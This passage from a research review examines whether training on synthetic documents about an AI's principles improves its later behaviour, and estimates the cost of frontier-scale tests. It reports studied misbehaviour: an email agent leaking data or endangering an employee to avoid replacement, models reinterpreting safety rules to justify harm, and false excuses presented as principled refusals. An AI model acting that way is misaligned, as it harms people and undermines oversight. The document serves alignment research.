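Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that its examples neither demonstrate nor contradict. The documents transferred weakly to the charter's two untaught clauses, and a similar result appeared in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4. The Python 4 documents covered eight rules, such as ending every statement with two semicolons. Fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of the rules and never used the other four. Before fine-tuning, the GLM-based model followed the four undemonstrated rules in 75% of the problems designed to test them. This fell to 68% after training on 256 examples and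 50% after 1,024. In a 12-billion-parameter model, it fell from 48% to 9%. Both models followed the demonstrated rules more often after fine-tuning.

This counts against Kutasov and colleagues' suggestion that a model falls back on its documents wherever post-training gives no guidance. In Python 4, leaving rules out of post-training was enough to weaken them. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model gave a milder result. Use of the undemonstrated rules rose during training but levelled off near 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

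The Python 4 experiment also shows why a test of description-following has to check for the described behaviour itself. Models trained on more documents solved more problems whose reference solution used an untaught rule, but they did so mostly by finding workarounds. The researchers had first taken the improvement as evidence that the models had adopted the rules.

These experiments also overstate the effect of description alone, because the charter documents include worked cases. When the researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on documents with qualitative descriptions in place of all the worked cases, it followed the charter 37% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, compared with 65% with the worked cases and 22% for the control. Description alone therefore produced about a third of the gain over the control.

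### Studies in which the documents helped

The best evidence on the other side comes from post-training that teaches the same behaviour as the documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which states how a developer wants its model to behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the spec. In the test, each model was a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

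Documents and conversations together reduced the rate of harmful actions in two open models, from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Conversations with written reasoning, but no documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. Neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the combined result. These figures are averages over four training seeds, which is better replication than most of the studies here have.

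Adding explanations of the values behind each rule in the spec reduced harmful behaviour, and so did adding detailed subrules. Explanations were better than subrules at stopping models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents helped at every size when the conversations had no written reasoning. With reasoning and enough conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions were close to zero. Perhaps intensive reasoning training makes the documents redundant, or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

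Baines and colleagues repeated part of this work in Qwen2.5-32B and got similar rates, 6% with the documents and 44% without. When they replaced 2% of the conversations with ones that violated the spec, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. The document-trained model was no longer well behaved, but the documents still lowered the rate by 34 points, compared with 38 before. The odds ratio shrank more, from about 12 to 4. With 20% of the conversations violating the spec, the document-trained model behaved as badly as the original chat model.

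The outcome probably differs from that of the trading experiment because of the other 98% of the examples, which supported the spec here but supported nothing in the trading world. The claim that "midtraining is not robust to 2% conflicting data" therefore depends on the whole fine-tuning mix.

A simpler experiment by Li and colleagues tested whether documents can determine what a model infers from the same examples. Two 8-billion-parameter models learned identical cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One was trained on documents attributing these preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other on documents attributing them to pro-American values. Each model's preferences in other domains, including art and politics, then matched the explanation in its documents. However, documents about American values might make a model more pro-American even without the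 cheese examples. Baines and colleagues used the interaction formula, with cheese preferences in place of safety data, to separate this effect from the documents' influence on what models learn from the examples. Across six models and both document sets, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the strongest result for affordability showed almost no effect for American values, but with one seed per case, it is hard to tell real differences between models from noise.

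The evidence from developers working at production scale is also favourable, though harder to check. *Teaching Claude Why* found that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) improved behaviour on agentic tests unlike the training data. It also found that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini's good traits and then on conversations showing those traits. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, which included multi-turn and agentic ones. Results on most of the tests also improved with the documents, which often added to the benefit of the conversations.

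Getting there took the team many weeks of failed attempts. Their early document-trained models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Several attempts also damaged the model's abilities, which made the safety results hard to interpret. A model that can no longer call tools can't use them to do harm, and it may produce a false excuse that looks like a principled refusal. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, as did explaining in each document why the model acted as it did. The researchers did not test most of these choices one at a time.

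*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) falls between the positive and negative results. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the documents helped in several settings, but helped less when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

Training on documents can also reduce the harm done by bad post-training data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new token for a special mode in which AIs may misbehave for research. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens about this mode, mixed with an equal amount of replay data, and then on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned it. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt saying that it was in the special mode. When they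 tested it without that prompt, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time and was misaligned 17% of the time on other tests. The rates were 49% and 41% for a control that had the same final fine-tuning and the same wording in its prompt but wasn't trained on the documents.

That control makes the result convincing, because it shows that the prompt's wording alone was not enough to produce it. The documents' meaning persisted through 258 million tokens of unrelated chat training and changed what the model learned afterwards. The practical benefit is smaller, because an ordinary prompt that told the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning worked at least as well without any special documents. The result also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts resembling the training prompts brought back some of the misbehaviour.

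### What could explain the disagreement

The most likely explanation is that documents mainly change what a model learns from later examples, so they need suitable examples to have much effect. In the spec experiments, documents alone had far less effect than documents and conversations together. The reasoning training in the experiment at OpenAI included no conversations demonstrating good conduct, so it resembles Li and colleagues' documents-only arm, and one would expect a weak result on agentic tests.

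Tice's documents also mostly tell stories about various AI systems facing a choice, while the spec and Gemini documents describe and explain the model's own principles, which a model can apply to itself more directly. The trading experiments suggest that this difference isn't the whole explanation, since telling models that they were the dispatchers in question did not restore the charter's influence.

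Long reinforcement learning is a weaker explanation. It may well erode some effects, but the expected order on the original questions survived it, and Anthropic reports that its constitution documents still helped afterward. Model size doesn't explain the difference between the positive and negative studies either, because documents failed in a 110-billion-parameter model when the examples conflicted with them and worked well in 32-billion-parameter models when the examples supported them.

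A few additional arms would distinguish these explanations:

| Possible explanation | Arms to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents need matching examples | Aligned, misaligned and neutral documents, each with and without a few thousand well-behaved conversations before reasoning training | The aligned arm leads on agentic tests only with the conversations |
| Stories about other AIs transfer poorly | The same number of tokens about the model's own principles, with identical post-training | Principles beat stories on tests unlike either |
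| The subject matters more than the message | Documents about AI safety that describe no AI's conduct | They help as much as documents about aligned AI |
| Conflicting examples override documents | Treated and control arms with 0%, 2% and 10% conflicting examples among supporting ones | The gap between the arms closes as conflict increases |
| Reinforcement learning erodes the effect | Tests of each arm before, during and after a long run | A gap present at the start shrinks steadily |

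The comparison with and without well-behaved conversations should come first, because it could reconcile the largest positive and negative results. The conversations have to be the same in all three document arms and should stay single-turn, so that the agentic tests still measure transfer. Tice's original questions are worth keeping to check that the documents had some effect. If the arms differ on those questions but not on the agentic tests, even with the conversations, the effect of the documents has failed to generalise. If the arms don't differ on either, the dose or the training procedure may have been too weak to test the hypothesis.

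## What a credible test at frontier scale would cost

Most of the comparisons proposed so far need several arms and several runs of each. That is affordable for a 7-billion-parameter model. At frontier scale, one extra arm trained from scratch would cost more than a billion dollars, so a laboratory has to decide which questions need a frontier model and which it can answer with a smaller one.

### From model size to GPU-hours

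The costs here rest on the same estimate of training compute as the scaling sweeps:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two of these, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, an omission that matters mainly for very long documents. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only the active ones.

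For the models that Tice and colleagues trained, the rule gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or 2.3 × 10²² operations. Each run took 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, so 20,000 hours could supply up to 7.1 × 10²² operations. Each run therefore achieved about 32% of the peak rate. This percentage, called utilisation, is ordinary for large training runs, so the reported hours are consistent with the rule.

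The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 22,000 times the compute of one of Tice's runs, and would take about 440 million H100-hours at the same utilisation. A model with a trillion active parameters would use that much compute on about 83 trillion tokens, roughly eight times the 10-trillion-token corpus in earlier examples. The frontier costs below are for this hypothetical model.

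The estimate could be too high or too low. Developers of closed models rarely publish their compute, and Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The total for Grok 4 may also include reinforcement learning, in which case pretraining alone took less. But Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run in October 2026 would use about seven times as much compute as Grok 4's, and a full extra arm would cost about seven times as much.

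### What a GPU-hour costs

Hourly rental prices for an H100 vary by more than a factor of two. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for completed rentals from smaller, specialised cloud companies in mid-October. Advertised prices are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists November medians of $3.26 for reserved capacity and $3.92 on demand. Amazon charged $5.97 in October for blocks of time paid for in advance, up from $5.19 in August, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

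The most relevant price is for a whole cluster. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen describes a report that SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s (H100s with more memory) at around $5 an hour each.

| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | One full frontier arm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed H100 rentals | $2.74 | $1.2 billion |
| Listed, reserved | $3.26 | $1.4 billion |
| Listed, on demand | $3.92 | $1.7 billion |
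| Large H200 cluster, asking price | about $5 | $2.2 billion |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks | $5.97 | $2.6 billion |

The calculations below use $3, which makes a full arm $1.3 billion. At SpaceX's asking price, every compute cost would be two thirds higher.

A low rental price doesn't help if no GPUs are available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an H100 index of $2.82 but marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. That spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September. A laboratory that owns its GPUs doesn't need to rent them, but it can't use them for other work while they run the test.

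The figure also omits staff, failed runs, data storage and the pilot experiments that any large run needs. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic could reduce it. As a rough check, the same method gives about $90 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas comments from Anthropic suggested "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI derived its compute estimate from those comments, so the check isn't independent, but it suggests that assuming $3 an hour at 32% utilisation slightly overstates the cost.

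### Cheaper designs on the same basis

This table gives the training cost of each additional arm, before post-training:

| Design | H100-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Second full run | 440 million | $1.3 billion |
| Branch over the last tenth of a frontier run | 44 million | $132 million |
| From scratch, a tenth of frontier compute | 44 million | $132 million |
| From scratch, a hundredth of frontier compute | 4.4 million | $13 million |
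| Continued pretraining on a billion tokens | 5,300 | $16,000 |
| Canary documents in a planned run | almost none | almost nothing |

**A second full run** is the only design that combines frontier ability with exposure from the start of training. It could also test whether ordinary web text about AI makes a frontier model less aligned, by filtering that text out of one run. The model the laboratory already planned to train can serve as the control if both runs use the same initial weights and data order.

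Even so, a single pair of runs could establish only that a large effect exists and its direction. Assuming a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, a pair has a 90% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 14 points or more. Detecting a 6-point effect takes six runs per arm, as calculated earlier. The 11 runs beyond the planned one would cost about $14.5 billion. Nobody is likely to pay that to measure one effect, so a precise estimate at full frontier scale is not feasible for now.

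**Branching** starts from a checkpoint saved at 90% of a planned run. Copies of the checkpoint then train on the last tenth of the data, each with different documents mixed in. The learning rate doesn't have to follow the main run's schedule. Bordt and Pawelczyk followed the schedule of a much longer run for 90,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000. A laboratory could do the same from a checkpoint in the middle of its run and have finished models to compare before the main run ends.

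Branches can show whether documents added late in training affect a real frontier model, whether the effect persists, and which of two document sets works better. Because every branch shares the first 90% of training, they can't show what the same documents would have done earlier or what the web text in that portion has already done. Repeating a branch with new seeds also understates the variation between full runs.

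**A smaller run from scratch** has the opposite strengths. For $132 million, a laboratory can buy either one branch of the frontier model or one complete run with a tenth of the compute. Runs with a hundredth of the compute are probably better value. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens costs $13 million, so ten runs cost the same as one branch. Ten runs are enough to estimate the size of an effect and the noise between seeds, and a model of this size should be able to attempt agentic tasks that Tice's models could not. The laboratory would still have to extrapolate the result over a tenfold increase in parameters and a hundredfold increase in compute.

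Continued pretraining on a billion tokens would take about five hours on 1,000 GPUs, though such a short job may run less efficiently. This test can show whether a frontier base model responds to concentrated documents and screen out document sets that have no effect, but not whether the same documents would matter when scattered among trillions of other tokens. A null result also wouldn't rule out an effect of early exposure, since Minder and colleagues found such an effect that comments added late in training did not reproduce.

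**Canary documents** cost so little because they can replace ordinary text in a run that is happening anyway. Adding the 144 million tokens in the larger version of the design described earlier, instead of replacing text, would take about 760 H100-hours, or $2,300. The highest dose may be too low for a corpus of 83 trillion tokens, but 20 more assistants with 100,000 documents each would add only a billion tokens and $16,000.

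This is the cheapest way to find out whether a frontier model acts on descriptions in its pretraining data, and how much of that text it takes. It does not show whether general statements about AI change the model's own behavior.

### Documents, post-training and evaluation

Synthetic documents are cheap to generate. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the 500 million synthetic tokens in a continued-pretraining arm cost $500. Supplying 1% of a full frontier corpus would take 830 billion tokens and cost $830,000. Drafts, revisions and rejected documents might multiply these amounts by five. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026, so generation and training need separate cost estimates.

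Generating enough varied documents is harder than paying for them. At the average length of Tice's documents, 830 billion tokens is about 1.1 billion documents, and a generator may run out of new ways to describe an AI's conduct long before producing that many. Repeating a smaller set would change the experiment, because the model would train on the same wording many times.

Post-training is the largest cost in the short experiments. Supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens, about the amount Tice and colleagues used, takes 21,000 H100-hours on the trillion-parameter model, or $63,000, which is four times the cost of the continued pretraining. If a laboratory also spends just 1% of the pretraining compute on reinforcement learning, each arm costs another $13 million, more than 800 times the cost of the continued pretraining. It therefore makes sense to screen document sets after supervised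 fine-tuning and carry only the most promising ones through the whole pipeline.

Forced-choice questions add almost nothing to the cost, and even agentic tests are inexpensive compared with training. If each arm attempts 1,000 tasks five times and generates 100,000 tokens per attempt, it will produce 500 million tokens. That would take about 2,800 H100-hours, or about $8,000 in compute per arm, assuming 10% utilisation because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training. Paying people to write realistic tasks and check the grading would probably cost more.

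### Delay, risk to the product and disclosure

A laboratory may care more about time than the rental bill. On a cluster of 50,000 H100s, a full extra arm would take a year and a branch about 37 days. If the cluster would otherwise be training the next product, the experiment would delay that product by the same amount of time. Money is less of an obstacle for the largest buyers. Sen reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing are due to reach $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. At $5 per H100-hour, a full arm would cost about as much as three weeks of those payments.

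Planted documents can also harm a product. After post-training, the three models that Tice and colleagues trained on alignment documents in unfiltered corpora averaged 45% to 47% on seven ability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. Part of that gap may be noise, but a developer has little reason to risk lower performance in a model it plans to sell. Canary documents about harmless habits pose a much smaller risk. Documents about misaligned AI belong only in separate branches that the developer never deploys, and it has to secure those branches' weights as carefully as the product's.

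The burden of disclosure is the hardest to estimate. Outsiders need the model's size, the number of training tokens, the dose and the training schedule to judge the result, and developers usually keep these secret. A laboratory could publish the dose as a share of the corpus and the score of every arm, and let an outside evaluator check the rest under a confidentiality agreement. It should also register the stopping rules with that evaluator before training, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the laboratory would have published a result that made its model look bad.

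### Whether a capable model would recognise the documents as fabricated

A frontier test could fail because a capable model might learn to treat synthetic documents as a separate kind of text with little bearing on the real world, much as Berglund and colleagues' models learned which news source was reliable. Small experiments wouldn't reveal this problem. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why, and synthetic documents come from other language models and describe events that nothing else in the corpus mentions.

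Some critics of alignment pretraining expect it to do harm rather than have no effect. The pretraining corpus also contains many stories about a character who discovers that his world is a deception and turns against whoever built it. A model that recognized thousands of accounts of well-behaved AIs as fabricated might identify with that character and come to distrust its developers. Distrust formed in pretraining could also be harder to remove than a fault introduced later.

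Defenders of the method reply that a model in pretraining has no settled personality and little awareness of its situation, so it cannot resent the documents. To object later, it would have to recall them in detail and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text in its training data. Critics answer that the model may not need detailed recall. It could represent real and fabricated documents differently during pretraining, and the assistant produced by post-training could use that difference when it reasons about how it was made.

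The evidence so far doesn't settle whether synthetic documents make a model distrustful, and nobody in this dispute has produced direct evidence that they do. Slocum and colleagues found that a document's stated source didn't affect whether models believed its claims, but that belief in the most implausible claims was fragile. A larger model with a more detailed picture of the world may find more claims implausible. The scale of training data also differs, since Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens per model, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion in total.

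Developers can avoid the deception by stating in the documents that they are stories written to give the model a good starting point. They could also give more weight to real texts that portray AI well, although there may be too few.

A model may learn less from synthetic documents if they look fabricated. This matters little to a developer who only wants to know whether alignment documents produce a lasting improvement in its model. It matters more to someone studying self-fulfilling misalignment, who uses synthetic documents as a substitute for web text, because a null result would then be weak evidence about the effect of real web text. Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem because it adds no documents, but it requires training from scratch.

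It would help to add an arm to the cheap experiments whose documents say that they are synthetic. If it does as well as the ordinary arm, hiding the documents' origin serves no purpose. It would also help to ask each model to tell planted documents from real ones on the same subjects. If larger models are better at this and also show smaller effects, the objection becomes much more serious.

### A programme in stages

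The cheap designs should come first, with a result specified in advance that would prevent the laboratory from paying for the next one. These costs include post-training but not document generation, evaluation or staff:

| Stage | What the laboratory trains | Compute cost | Result that stops the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small models from scratch, and short continued pretraining of a frontier base model | $2 million | Aligned and misaligned arms score alike in both experiments |
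| 2 | Canary documents in the next planned frontier run | under $0.1 million | The model can state the planted habits but never acts on them |
| 3 | Models with a hundredth of frontier compute | $130 million | The arms differ by less than 7 points on agentic tests |
| 4 | Three branches over the last tenth of a frontier run | $435 million | The aligned branch leads the misaligned one by less than 8 points |
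| 5 | One full frontier arm | $1.3 billion | It differs from the planned model by less than 8 points |

Stage 1 has two parts because a null result from either one alone would not justify stopping. The small models are trained on the documents throughout pretraining but may lack the ability to apply them. The frontier model has that ability, but its training includes the documents only at a late stage. The small-model experiment has aligned, misaligned and neutral arms at the model size Tice and colleagues used, with six runs of each, for $1.1 million. The frontier experiment adds an openly synthetic arm and runs each of its four arms three times, for just under $1 million with supervised fine-tuning. The comparison should use topics that the documents don't cover. If neither experiment then finds a difference between the aligned and misaligned arms, there is little reason to continue.

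Stage 2 has to fit the developer's training calendar, because the documents must be ready before the run starts. If the finished model can't state the planted habits, the dose was too low and the laboratory should repeat the stage in a later run. If it can state them but doesn't act on them, it is unlikely to act on general claims about AI that the rest of the corpus contradicts. A frontier model will probably pass this test, and the main benefit would then be measuring how behaviour changes with dose, which would guide the later stages.

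In stage 3, three runs in each of the aligned, misaligned and neutral arms cost about $119 million in total. With three runs per arm, a difference between arms of less than about 7 points is hard to distinguish from zero. Before stage 3 training starts, the laboratory should use the stage 1 results to predict the outcome.

It should also branch each of the three neutral runs twice for the last tenth of training, once with aligned documents and once with misaligned ones, which would cost another $8 million. The branches would show whether late documents reproduce the effect of early ones at this scale. If late documents reproduce less than half of the effect, stage 4 isn't worth its price.

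Stage 4 tests the aligned, misaligned and neutral documents in the frontier model, with reinforcement learning for each branch. It can reuse the documents from stage 3, since 1% of the last tenth of the frontier corpus and 1% of the smaller corpus are both 83 billion tokens. The 8-point threshold is the margin of error for one run per arm at a standard deviation of 3 points.

The first four stages cost about $570 million in compute, less than half the price of one full arm. A laboratory should pay for stage 5 only if stages 3 and 4 both suggest an effect of at least 14 points, because a single pair of full runs would probably miss a smaller one. The laboratory should also have a question that only a complete run can answer, such as whether removing web text about AI changes a frontier model. If it only wants to know whether to add alignment documents to its next model, it can stop after stage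 4.
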